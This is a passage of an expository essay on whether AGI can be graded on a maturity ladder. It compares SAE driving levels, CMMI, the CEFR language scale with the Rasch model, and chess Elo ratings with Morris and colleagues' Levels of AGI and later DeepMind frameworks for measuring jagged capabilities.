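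Level 5 is much less useful for measuring progress. Waymo covers more of Level 5's range by operating in five metropolitan areas than it would in one, but SAE provides no unit for measuring the rest. An analyst could measure the share of American roads the cars can use, of trips they could complete, or of weather conditions they can handle. These measures would give different answers, and the standard has no rule for choosing among them.

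Nobody could work through every case, but individual cases are easier to judge. Given a road and a day's weather, a tester can usually decide whether an ordinary driver could have managed, and therefore whether Level 5 covers the case. The tester can then check whether the car managed.

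## Whether grading requires a defined scope

A tester can judge Level 5 driving one road at a time because driving is a single task. AGI has no such task. Several critics of AI research see this as a serious obstacle to testing, and their objections can be combined into an argument that no ladder for AGI could work at all:

1. To grade a system, someone has to test it.
2. A test requires a statement of what the system should do and under which conditions.
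3. A system meant to do anything, anywhere, comes with no such statement.
4. So nobody can grade such a system.

The SAE levels are an exception to the first premise, since manufacturers assign them from a feature's design. But a grade for how well something performs does need evidence. The readiness levels support the second premise, because an assessor who doesn't know that a device is going to Venus can't choose the right test for it.

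### Three separate criticisms

None of the critics states the whole argument. They make different claims, and each is narrower than the conclusion above.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres come closest to arguing that grading requires a defined scope, though their claim is about safety. In the abstract of their 2024 paper on the beliefs behind the pursuit of AGI, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they write that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles, but that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes their reason, which is that if a system is supposed to perform any task, "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine what people should and should not use it for.

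One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. Nobody could have listed in advance everything that "and more" covered, or cleared the model as safe for all of it. But the example also counts against the wider conclusion, because summarising a paper is a definite task, and a model that makes up a paper's findings has failed at it, whatever else the model was for.

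A second criticism is about measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of test data with a scoring rule, and researchers sometimes present one as a measure of a general ability such as "language understanding". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares such benchmarks to the museum in the children's book that inspired its title. The museum supposedly contains everything in the world, but the Muppet Grover finds a door there marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The problem is one of *construct validity*, which is how well a test represents what researchers claim to measure with it.

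Raji and colleagues' example from language research is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its creators collected 30 proposals for tasks through an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them to eight or nine by practical criteria, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. Most of these tasks ask a model to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, added question answering and a few other formats. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues object that nobody had chosen the tasks as a systematic sample of the skills that understanding a language requires, so a high score showed little more than that a model could do those tasks. They think adding tasks would not help.

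They explicitly set AGI aside and discuss claims of generality for single abilities, such as vision or language. They want benchmarks to cover concrete, well-scoped tasks, and recommend other methods for studying broader abilities, including systematic test suites, audits, adversarial testing and error analysis. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) similarly argues that limited benchmarks cannot characterise broader capabilities, even in combination, but it concedes that claims of generality are hard to disprove conclusively.

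The third criticism concerns the choice of research goals. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they believe talk of AGI makes worse. One is *underspecification*, where a vague goal or concept causes problems later. If researchers haven't decided what they are trying to build, they can't say which result would be evidence that they hadn't built it, and their evaluations are vague too. A related trap is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for.

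They list eight things that machine learning researchers have meant by generality. These include how many kinds of task a model can do, how well it performs on data it was not trained on, how many kinds of input it accepts, and whether people find its performance surprising. One laboratory could therefore call its model more general because it now handles video, and another because its model does better on unfamiliar problems. Without a further definition of generality, nobody could say which had made more progress. This supports the third premise well, because even people who agree on the goal of generality may disagree about what to test.

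Blili-Hamelin and colleagues nevertheless treat the Levels of AGI as a serious reply to their position. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements that earlier accounts had treated as one, and they accept that someone might keep AGI as a goal while avoiding the traps. They still advise against it, partly because they want many specific goals and AGI usually appeals to people as a single unifying vision. They also argue that the term attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. These are reasons to choose other goals, but they don't imply that AI systems are impossible to grade.

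Not everyone who uses the term AGI means a system for everything, either. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper led by Blili-Hamelin, warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating ideas of AGI as more uniform than they are. The definitions that Gebru and Torres quote do differ. One, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, is "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", which fits the third premise exactly. Another, from the AI researcher Peter Voss, covers only the cognitive abilities of "a smart, well-educated human", which is vague but excludes some things, such as physical work.

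Even if a system were meant for everything, that would not by itself rule out a maturity ladder, because grading does not require a complete account of the thing being graded. People have graded organisations, language learners and chess players for decades without one.

### CMMI and continual improvement

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) is the successor to the software ladder that made maturity models popular in the late 1980s. It grades an organisation's processes. At Level 1, "Initial", results depend largely on individual effort. At Level 2, "Managed", each project plans and tracks its work. At Level 3, "Defined", projects adapt the organisation's standard processes. At Level 4, "Quantitatively Managed", managers use statistics to control those processes.

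Level 5, "Optimizing", has no finished state, so an organisation could keep improving indefinitely and still be at Level 5. According to *Maturity Level 5 Optimizing (CMMI-ACQ)*, a guide by the consultancy wibas, an organisation at this level continually improves its processes and revises its objectives as its business changes. wibas explains that managers at Level 4 use data to understand and control the work of projects, while at Level 5 they combine data from several projects to find and correct the whole organisation's shortcomings.

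Two things take the place of a defined end product. The first is the model's list of practices for each level, which gives an appraiser something definite to look for. In a formal appraisal, according to IEEE's *Capability maturity model*, certified appraisers examine documents, interview staff and verify that people follow the processes they have written down. The second is the organisation's own purposes. The CMMI Institute advises organisations to base their improvement goals on their business objectives, so an insurer and a maker of aircraft software can reach the same level while trying to improve different things.

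The levels are ordered this way because each one makes the next possible. A company can't learn much by comparing statistics across projects if every project works in its own way, so shared processes have to come before statistical control. And managers can hardly tell whether a change has improved a process without reliable measurements of its earlier performance. The readiness levels are instead ordered by how close a device is to its mission.

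Some evidence suggests that the levels matter for the software that organisations produce. In *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, Michael Diaz and Joseph Sligo (1997) compared 34 projects in Motorola's Government Electronics Division, using the original Capability Maturity Model. They counted defects during development relative to the amount of code, and converted all code to equivalent lines of assembly language to compare projects in different programming languages.

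| Level | Projects | Defects per million equivalent lines | Productivity relative to Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | No figure | No figure |
| 2 | 9 | 890 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 411 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 205 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 9 | 126 | 2.8 |

The defect rate fell by roughly half from Level 2 to Level 3, by roughly half again from Level 3 to Level 4, and by somewhat less from Level 4 to Level 5, so Level 5 projects had about a seventh of the defects of Level 2 projects. Productivity dipped at Level 3 before it rose, so a higher level did not mean better results on every measure.

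These figures come from one division of one company, and project teams assessed their own levels. The study also did not assign projects to levels at random, so projects with more experienced staff or more predictable work may have found it easier both to reach a high level and to avoid defects. Still, the defect rate falls at every step, and many maturity models lack evidence this strong.

A CMMI level does not measure whether a product is worth having. A Level 5 organisation might build a program that nobody needs, on schedule and with very few defects. High levels may also have drawbacks that the grade does not show. Microsoft's *Background to CMMI* describes less mature firms as chaotic and unpredictable but often more innovative, and warns of bureaucracy and long lead times in more mature ones. It adds that CMMI's designers meant the model mainly as a guide to improvement, and that assessment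 was secondary.

### Language levels and the Rasch model

Human language is closer to AGI in that nobody could list everything a speaker might need to understand or express. Yet schools, employers and immigration offices across Europe grade language ability on one ladder, the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, which the Council of Europe published in 2001.

The framework has six main levels: A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2. Each has descriptors, which are short statements of what a learner can do. An A1 learner can answer simple personal questions if the other person speaks slowly and is willing to help. A B1 learner can deal with most situations that come up while travelling. A C2 learner can "understand with ease virtually everything heard or read". C2 is the top level, but the framework states that it does not mean the competence of a native speaker, so the ladder ends at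 a convenient point that learners can still progress beyond.

The descriptors replace the target, but someone has to put them in order. Brian North and Günther Schneider did much of this work in a Swiss research project between 1993 and 1996, which they describe in *Scaling Descriptors for Language Proficiency Scales* (1998). They used the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch's statistical model, which places people and tasks on the same scale.

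In the simplest version of the model, each learner has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty b, and the probability that the learner succeeds depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

If a learner's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability of success is 50 percent. The unit of the scale is the logit. A learner whose ability is one logit above the task's difficulty has a 73 percent chance of success, and a learner one logit below has a 27 percent chance.

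The model is useful because the difficulty drops out when one compares two learners. The odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are e^(θ − b). For two learners with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ who attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is

e^(θ₁ − b) / e^(θ₂ − b) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

The comparison between two learners is the same whether the task is easy or hard. Similarly, a learner's ability does not affect the comparison between two tasks. An analyst can therefore compare learners who attempted different tasks, if enough tasks or learners overlap to connect the results. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. In Stevens's terms, this makes the logit scale an interval scale, with a zero that the analyst chooses.

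All this holds only if the model fits the data. For it to fit, one ability must account for success on all the tasks, so that the tasks that are harder for beginners are also harder for advanced learners. If some learners find telephone calls easier than letters and others find the reverse, a single number can't describe both groups well.

The Swiss researchers began with about 2,000 descriptors from existing language scales. In 32 workshops, teachers sorted them by the skill they described and picked out the clear and useful ones. The researchers put the best descriptors into questionnaires of about 50 items, with some items shared between questionnaires to link the results. At the end of the 1994 and 1995 school years, teachers rated learners from their own classes on each item. Almost 300 teachers and about 2,800 learners of English, French and German took part. The teachers also rated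 video recordings of some of the learners, which let the researchers adjust for how strict each teacher was. Because the teachers used a five-point rating instead of yes or no, the analysis used an extended form of the model, based on the same principle.

The result was a difficulty value for each descriptor. The values were remarkably stable: for the descriptors that the researchers used in both years, the correlation between the two sets was 0.99. The researchers then divided the scale into levels. The lower limits of the six main levels, in logits, are approximately:

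| Level | Lower limit | Distance to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | −4.3 | 1.1 |
| A2 | −3.2 | 2.0 |
| B1 | −1.2 | 1.9 |
| B2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| C1 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| C2 | 3.9 | No higher level |

A2, B1 and B2 are each nearly twice as wide as A1 and C1, so the level names give only an order, and the distances come from the underlying scale. The boundaries are also partly a matter of choice. North and Schneider looked for bands of similar width and for natural breaks in the content of the descriptors, but others could have drawn more or fewer levels from the same data. The framework itself divides A2, B1 and B2 into lower and upper halves.

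The data also limited what the scale could cover. Descriptors for reading did not fit on the same dimension as those for speaking, so the researchers had to analyse the reading descriptors separately. They dropped descriptors of sociocultural competence and of several work tasks, such as formal meetings, partly because teachers who had never seen their students do these things had to guess. Simply averaging all the ratings would have hidden these problems.

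Glenn Fulcher (2004), in *Deluded by Artifices?*, raised the more basic objection that the scale records how difficult teachers think the descriptors are, and that no theory of language learning supports it. This is a fair description of the evidence. The high correlation shows that Swiss teachers agreed from one year to the next, but they could have shared a mistaken belief about what learners can do. Their agreement is still worth something, since they had watched these learners for months, but a certificate from an examination needs separate evidence that the examination matches the scale.

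A level also leaves out a great deal about the individual. Someone may read at C1 and speak at B1. A hospital hiring a nurse with B2 German knows that she can probably follow a conversation on a familiar subject, but not whether she can take a history from a patient who speaks a strong regional dialect. The hospital can use the general level to decide which candidates are worth testing for that.

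Researchers now apply item-response models, the family that includes the Rasch model, to AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports capability scores that rank models regardless of the mix of test items. The Swiss results concern human learners, so they do not establish whether a single dimension fits AI models.

### Elo ratings

The chess rating system is a ladder with neither descriptors nor a target. It uses only the results of games between players. Arpad Elo devised the system, and the international chess federation FIDE adopted it in 1970.

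The system predicts a player's expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, so E_A is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games, A should score about 76 points, for example with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

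After each game, the ratings move toward the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K controls how quickly ratings change. With K at 20, the favourite in this example gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. A draw loses the favourite about 5 points, because it was expected to score more than half a point. If the ratings are accurate, these gains and losses roughly cancel out over many games.

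The Elo formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a task. One logit equals about 174 rating points. Elo ratings therefore have the same interval property, at least where the model predicts results well, so a 200-point gap means the same expected score between beginners as between grandmasters. Like the Rasch scale, the Elo scale has no natural zero.

The evidence for a chess rating is a record of games, and anyone can check the rating by comparing the predicted scores with later results. The system doesn't require a description of good chess. It also has no highest level, so it did not need to change when computers became better than people.

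The highest rating any human has reached on FIDE's list is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. On lists for chess engines, the best are rated above 3,600. An engine gets such a rating through a chain of opponents. In 2005 the engine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ to ½. That score corresponds to a gap of about 415 points, and Adams was rated a little over 2,700, so the match suggests a rating above 3,100 for Hydra. Later engines could then earn higher ratings by beating earlier ones. A new engine that scores 76 percent against an opponent rated 3,100 would be rated about 3,300, even if it never plays a human.

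The chain is only as reliable as its links to human players, which rest on little data. Adams played only six games, and if he had drawn two of those he lost, the estimated gap would have fallen from 415 rating points to about 190. More matches today would not help much, because the gap is now so large that the human would score very few points. Under the formula, a person rated 700 points below an engine would score about 1.7 points in 100 games, and a person rated 800 below would score about 1.0. It would take thousands of games to tell these cases apart.

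Human players and engines therefore have separate rating pools, in which nearly all games are between members of the same pool. Results within a pool determine the rating differences between its members but not how the pool compares with another, because one could raise or lower all its ratings by the same amount without contradicting any result. In 2000, the Swedish Chess Computer Association lowered every rating on its list by 100 points to bring the engines closer to human ratings. Engine lists also use their own time limits, hardware and opening positions, so a rating of 3,600 on one of them is not exactly the rating the engine would earn in human tournaments.

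A small pool of players can distort ratings among humans too. Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia who played mostly against other inmates, had an American chess rating above 2,700 in 1996, close to that of the country's best players. He had won the games, but too few of his opponents had played anyone outside the prison for his rating to be comparable with ratings elsewhere.

Match results clearly show that engines are stronger than every human, but four-digit ratings make the size of the gap look much more certain than it is.

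Elo ratings also assume that strength in a game is one quantity. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found an exception in Go, which they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program that exploited a blind spot in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. KataGo would easily beat those amateurs, so no set of three ratings can fit all three matchups. A rating predicts results well against opponents similar to past ones, but may fail badly against someone who is looking for a weakness.

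A rating also doesn't measure how far an engine is from perfect play. Nobody knows what rating a perfect player would have, because nobody has solved chess.

### Which premise fails

The second premise, that a test requires stated functions and conditions, can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that the *test* needs its own tasks and conditions. This is true, and the three ladders meet that requirement. CMMI appraisers have a list of practices, language teachers have descriptors, and chess players have the rules of chess and a clock. The stronger reading is that nobody can design a test without a complete statement of what the *system* is for.

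The argument depends on the stronger reading of its second premise. Its third premise, that a system for everything lacks a scope, is supposed to show that the system's tests must lack one too. But a test can be much narrower than the thing it tests. Teachers can find out whether someone can cope with a train journey in French without describing a complete command of French. The second premise is therefore false on the stronger reading, and the conclusion does not follow from the weaker reading, which is true.

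How far the argument holds depends on the kind of grade. It fails for a claim that a system passed a stated test, because an evaluator can choose the tasks, the conditions and the pass mark. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes this sort of test for AGI. Some of its requirements cover an effectively unlimited number of cases, so it replaces them with finite sets of test cases that can be checked. As with Level 5 driving, passing supports the claim without proving it, and a single failure refutes it.

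It is harder to judge from such a pass how a system would do on tasks outside the test, and the criticism by Raji and colleagues still applies here. The Swiss project had a reason to generalise from some descriptors to others, because the ratings showed that learners who could do the harder things could usually do the easier ones. Where the data did not support this, as with reading, the researchers kept the scales apart. A collection of AI tasks needs similar evidence, not just the word "general" in the benchmark's name, before anyone can treat the score as a measure of general ability.

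Ranking one system above another requires even less. Chess players can be ranked without a pass mark or an agreed purpose for chess, as long as they compete under the same rules. Two general-purpose AI systems can compete at chess, translation or writing software, and each contest gives a ranking for that activity. If the rankings disagree, neither Elo's formula nor Rasch's provides the weights needed to combine them into an overall ranking.

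The argument largely succeeds only for **distance from a goal**. On the language scale, a learner at the bottom of B1 is about four logits short of C1. The distance is known because C1 has a place on the scale. A complete command of French has no such place, and neither does perfect chess or a fully improved company. An AI that can do everything would have none either, so nobody could calculate how far a system was from that goal, however precisely its present abilities were measured.

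Gebru and Torres's original claim about safety also still holds, because safety requires more assurance than any of these grades provides. A C1 certificate does not establish that its holder can interpret at a murder trial, so a court has to test for that separately. An AI developer can likewise test a system once somebody proposes a particular use, because the proposal supplies the functions and conditions, but it cannot certify the system for uses that nobody has yet described.

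## Human percentiles in place of a mission

An evaluator can choose tasks and a pass mark without fully specifying what an AI system is for. A ladder for AGI, however, needs pass marks that apply across very different tasks. Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI bases them on human performance, rating a system on each task by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. Chess and essay writing can then have the same thresholds, even though nobody could convert a chess rating into an essay mark.

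### The levels and their thresholds

Each level has a narrow and a general version. The examples date from 2023:

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT |
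| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish | None yet |

A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It is rated general at a given level if it reaches the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some. ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI because they were still Emerging on most tasks, including mathematics and questions of fact.

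Percentiles replace much of what a mission provides for the readiness levels. They give each task a pass mark. They also fix the order of the levels, because a system that outperforms 90 percent of skilled adults also outperforms 50 percent of them. The scale ends where no human does better than the system, although grading a system at that point raises other problems. But an evaluator can't work out from a percentile which tasks to set, or under what conditions.

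Morris and colleagues drew six principles from nine earlier definitions of AGI, and some of these narrow the choice of tasks. They judge a system by the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them, so it need not think like a person or be conscious. Physical tasks are optional. Demonstrating an ability is enough, even if nobody deploys the system, because otherwise laws or public opinion could decide whether AGI exists. Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than a standard benchmark.

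The sixth principle is to describe the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. This lets people who define AGI differently share one ladder, because their definitions correspond to different levels. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best fits many existing definitions. The principle avoids an argument about where the path ends, but evaluators still need tasks for every level, and the plan is for each level to have its own metrics.

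Two of the principles can support different ratings for the same system. The principle about potential supports rating the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, because its best pictures were of that quality. The principle about realistic tasks supports a lower rating, perhaps only Competent, because most people could not write the prompts that produced those pictures.

Morris and colleagues also propose a separate ladder for autonomy, which is closer to SAE's driving levels than their main ladder is because it describes how people and machines divide the work. It runs from a human doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but users can always choose less.

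### Which tasks, which people and how many

One of the nine earlier definitions describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues object that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Their own ladder specifies these only in part.

They name broad abilities that a benchmark should cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity. They do not specify the tasks, because choosing them is complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. Since no list of tasks could be complete, they want a "living benchmark" with a procedure for agreeing on new ones. If a system kept passing as testers added tasks, they would call it general for practical purposes, reasoning that any undiscovered failures would be too specialised or unusual to matter.

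This argument would be stronger if AI systems failed mainly on unusual tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of uneven performance, starts from a different pattern, in which a system answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one, sometimes because of a small change in wording or format. Such a failure can go unnoticed through many rounds of testing and still turn up in ordinary use.

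The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of tasks. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so evaluators would compare a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. For many skills, it is much less clear who counts as having the skill. Suppose that 1,000 adults in a town can translate from Portuguese, and 100 of them do it for a living. A system that translates better than all 900 amateurs and 40 of the professionals is at the 94th percentile of everyone who has the skill, which is Expert. Among the professionals alone, the same system is at the 40th percentile and falls short of Competent.

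Morris and colleagues are also undecided about how many tasks a system must pass. They write "most" where they define the levels and "the majority" where they discuss the benchmark, but then expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". They think it probably won't be all of the tasks, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They leave the exact share, and whether some tasks such as metacognitive ones should be compulsory, as open questions. They also write that evaluators can show a system is not at a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken strictly, this would let a few failures overturn a rating that the majority of tasks supported.

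### Ten scores and three possible levels

A hypothetical system shows how much these choices can matter. Evaluators test it on ten families of tasks, and its scores, as percentiles of skilled adults, are 99, 97, 95, 92, 91, 88, 70, 55, 40 and 20.

| Level | Threshold | Families that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile | 8 of 10 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 5 of 10 |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | 1 of 10 |

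If "most" means a simple majority, the system needs six families. Eight reach the 50th percentile but only five reach the 90th, so the system is a Competent AGI. If "most" means nine out of ten, it misses Competent by one family and is only an Emerging AGI. (This assumes that even the 20th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person.)

Suppose the family at the 95th percentile is writing, and the evaluators count fiction and non-fiction as two equal tasks. The system scores 95 on both. Six of its eleven scores are now 90 or above, a majority, so it becomes an Expert AGI even though its abilities haven't changed.

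Splitting can lower a rating too. If the evaluators instead divide the family at the 20th percentile into seven tasks, with the same score on each, eight of sixteen tasks reach the 50th percentile, and under the majority rule the system drops to Emerging. A stricter rule is harder to manipulate, but splitting can still satisfy it. To reach nine-tenths at the Competent threshold, the evaluators would have to divide the eight passing families into eighteen tasks, giving eighteen passes out of twenty.

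Evaluators could prevent this by giving each family a fixed weight and dividing that weight among the parts whenever they split a family, but they would then have to justify the weights. Spacecraft designers seldom face this problem, because the mission's requirements specify which functions are essential. A lander with excellent navigation still isn't ready if its heat shield doesn't work, even if it passes most of its tests.

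A living benchmark would make such changes routine. If the testers added a twelfth task to the version with two kinds of writing, and the system scored 60 on it, only six of the twelve scores would be at 90 or above, and the system would lose its Expert rating again. Proven space hardware can also lose its level without changing, but that happens because a new mission has new demands, while the system could lose its rating just because the testers thought of another task.

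If the system had scored 95 on every family, it would be an Expert AGI under any rule for "most", however the evaluators divided the families.

### Uneven capabilities

Real AI systems are uneven in ability, which researchers often call *jaggedness*. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) contrasts a DeepMind model's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with the mistakes such models make in elementary mathematics. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in February 2026 that this unevenness would have to be fixed before anyone achieves AGI.

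Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task i, they subtract the human average μ from the system's score x, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which is a measure of how much people's scores vary:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

A z-score of 1 means that the system is one standard deviation above the human average. The method limits z-scores to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman result does not swamp the rest. The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of the system's z-scores:

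J = √( (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)² )

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. People are also better at some things than others, so a system with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth. J is zero if the system is equally far above or below people on every task. A uniformly poor system also has a J of zero, so J is informative only alongside the average.

Morris, Altman and colleagues illustrate the method with two models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

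| Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. It falls from 1.50 for the older model to 0.91 for the newer one, because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics. The average z-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38, so the newer model is better and smoother on these two tests.

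The example is only an illustration, and two tests cannot describe a model. The result also depends strongly on the reference population. The mathematics average comes from experts, while the puzzle average comes from people in general. If the models were compared with ordinary adults in mathematics, both would probably reach the limit of 3. J would then be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one, so both would look more jagged.

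The difficulty of the tests sets another limit. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is only 1.57 standard deviations above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is about the 94th percentile, so the test cannot demonstrate Exceptional performance. A perfect AIME score has a z-score of 2.50. A model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore have a J of about 0.47, as if it were weak in visual reasoning. Demonstrating 99th-percentile performance requires a test hard enough to separate the best people from everyone else.

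Evaluators also have to choose the categories in a profile. Morris, Altman and colleagues consider cognitive abilities, practical skills and the ways people use AI. Leading cognitive theories have ten to twenty main categories, few enough to read at a glance. For practical skills, one American database lists 232 work activities and a European one about 14,000 skills. Such skills are closer to what people want done, but they are hard to list in full and change as work changes. Data on actual use describe a system's present effects well but lag behind its abilities.

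### The 2026 cognitive framework

Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divided general intelligence into ten cognitive "faculties" and compared a system with people on each one. Three of its authors had also worked on Levels of AGI. The new framework again uses human percentiles, but it produces a profile across the faculties instead of an overall level.

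| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and noticing unexpected changes |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking, including how confident to be |
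| Executive functions | Planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | Combining other faculties to solve problems in particular subjects |
| Social cognition | Interpreting other people and responding appropriately |

The first eight are building blocks, and the last two combine them. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

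Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on several tasks for each faculty, with different formats and levels of difficulty. Each task should isolate a particular ability. The tasks should be held out (unseen by developers and their models), because a model that has seen the answers may just repeat them. An independent body should check the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, a large sample of people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. The education requirement is there because real-world situations often call for knowledge that people develop at school and in adulthood.

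In the third stage, evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible patterns:

- A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world contexts.
- A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many contexts.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the sample may have missed some of the most able people, so this result would need further scrutiny.

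They consider a stronger test, requiring the system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate.

### The new reference population

The percentiles in this framework don't mean the same as those in the Levels of AGI, because the sample includes people who lack the skill. The difference can be large. Suppose that a share s of the sample has a skill, that everyone without it does worse than the system, and that the system is at percentile p among those who have it. Its percentile in the whole sample is

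100 × (1 − s) + s × p

If a tenth of the sample has the skill, a system at the 50th percentile of skilled people is at the 95th percentile overall. If only one person in a hundred has it, a system that barely matches the weakest practitioner is at the 99th. On the older ladder, however, the 99th percentile is the threshold for Exceptional and means that a system outperforms nearly every practitioner.

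The effect is greatest for specialist knowledge. The taxonomy includes medical, legal and financial knowledge under memory, and the median adult with a high-school diploma would probably be a weak standard for a medical examination. Nearly everyone can recognise objects and follow a conversation, so the two populations almost coincide for those tasks. The effect on a whole faculty's score depends on how many specialist tasks the faculty contains.

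The broader sample is a reasonable choice for showing whether a system has the range of abilities that educated adults usually have. Evaluators also don't have to decide who counts as a skilled adult for each task. But a buyer who wants to know whether a system can do a translator's job still needs to compare it with translators.

### What the profile settles and what it leaves open

The profile removes the need to decide what "most" means, and its second and third patterns require a result on all ten faculties. If the ten families in the invented example were these faculties, the system's scores of 40 and 20 would put it in the first pattern. Counting two kinds of writing separately would make no difference, because it would not raise either low score. Readers could also see which faculties were weak, which the label "Competent AGI" would hide. Morris and colleagues had already suggested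 that developers publish such a mixture of levels with each model.

The taxonomy also has a better basis for its categories than GLUE's informal survey of colleagues, because it draws on decades of research in psychology and neuroscience. That research is good evidence about people, but a system may combine or separate abilities in ways that people don't. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as perception by laser ranging.

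The boundaries between faculties still affect the result. Suppose problem solving included only two tasks, and a system scored at the 80th percentile on one and the 30th on the other. Averaging the two would put the system at 55 for problem solving, above the median. If the taxonomy treated the tasks as separate faculties, the system would fall below the median on one of them. Some of the actual boundaries are debatable. For example, the taxonomy puts working memory under executive functions, though working memory also draws on memory and attention.

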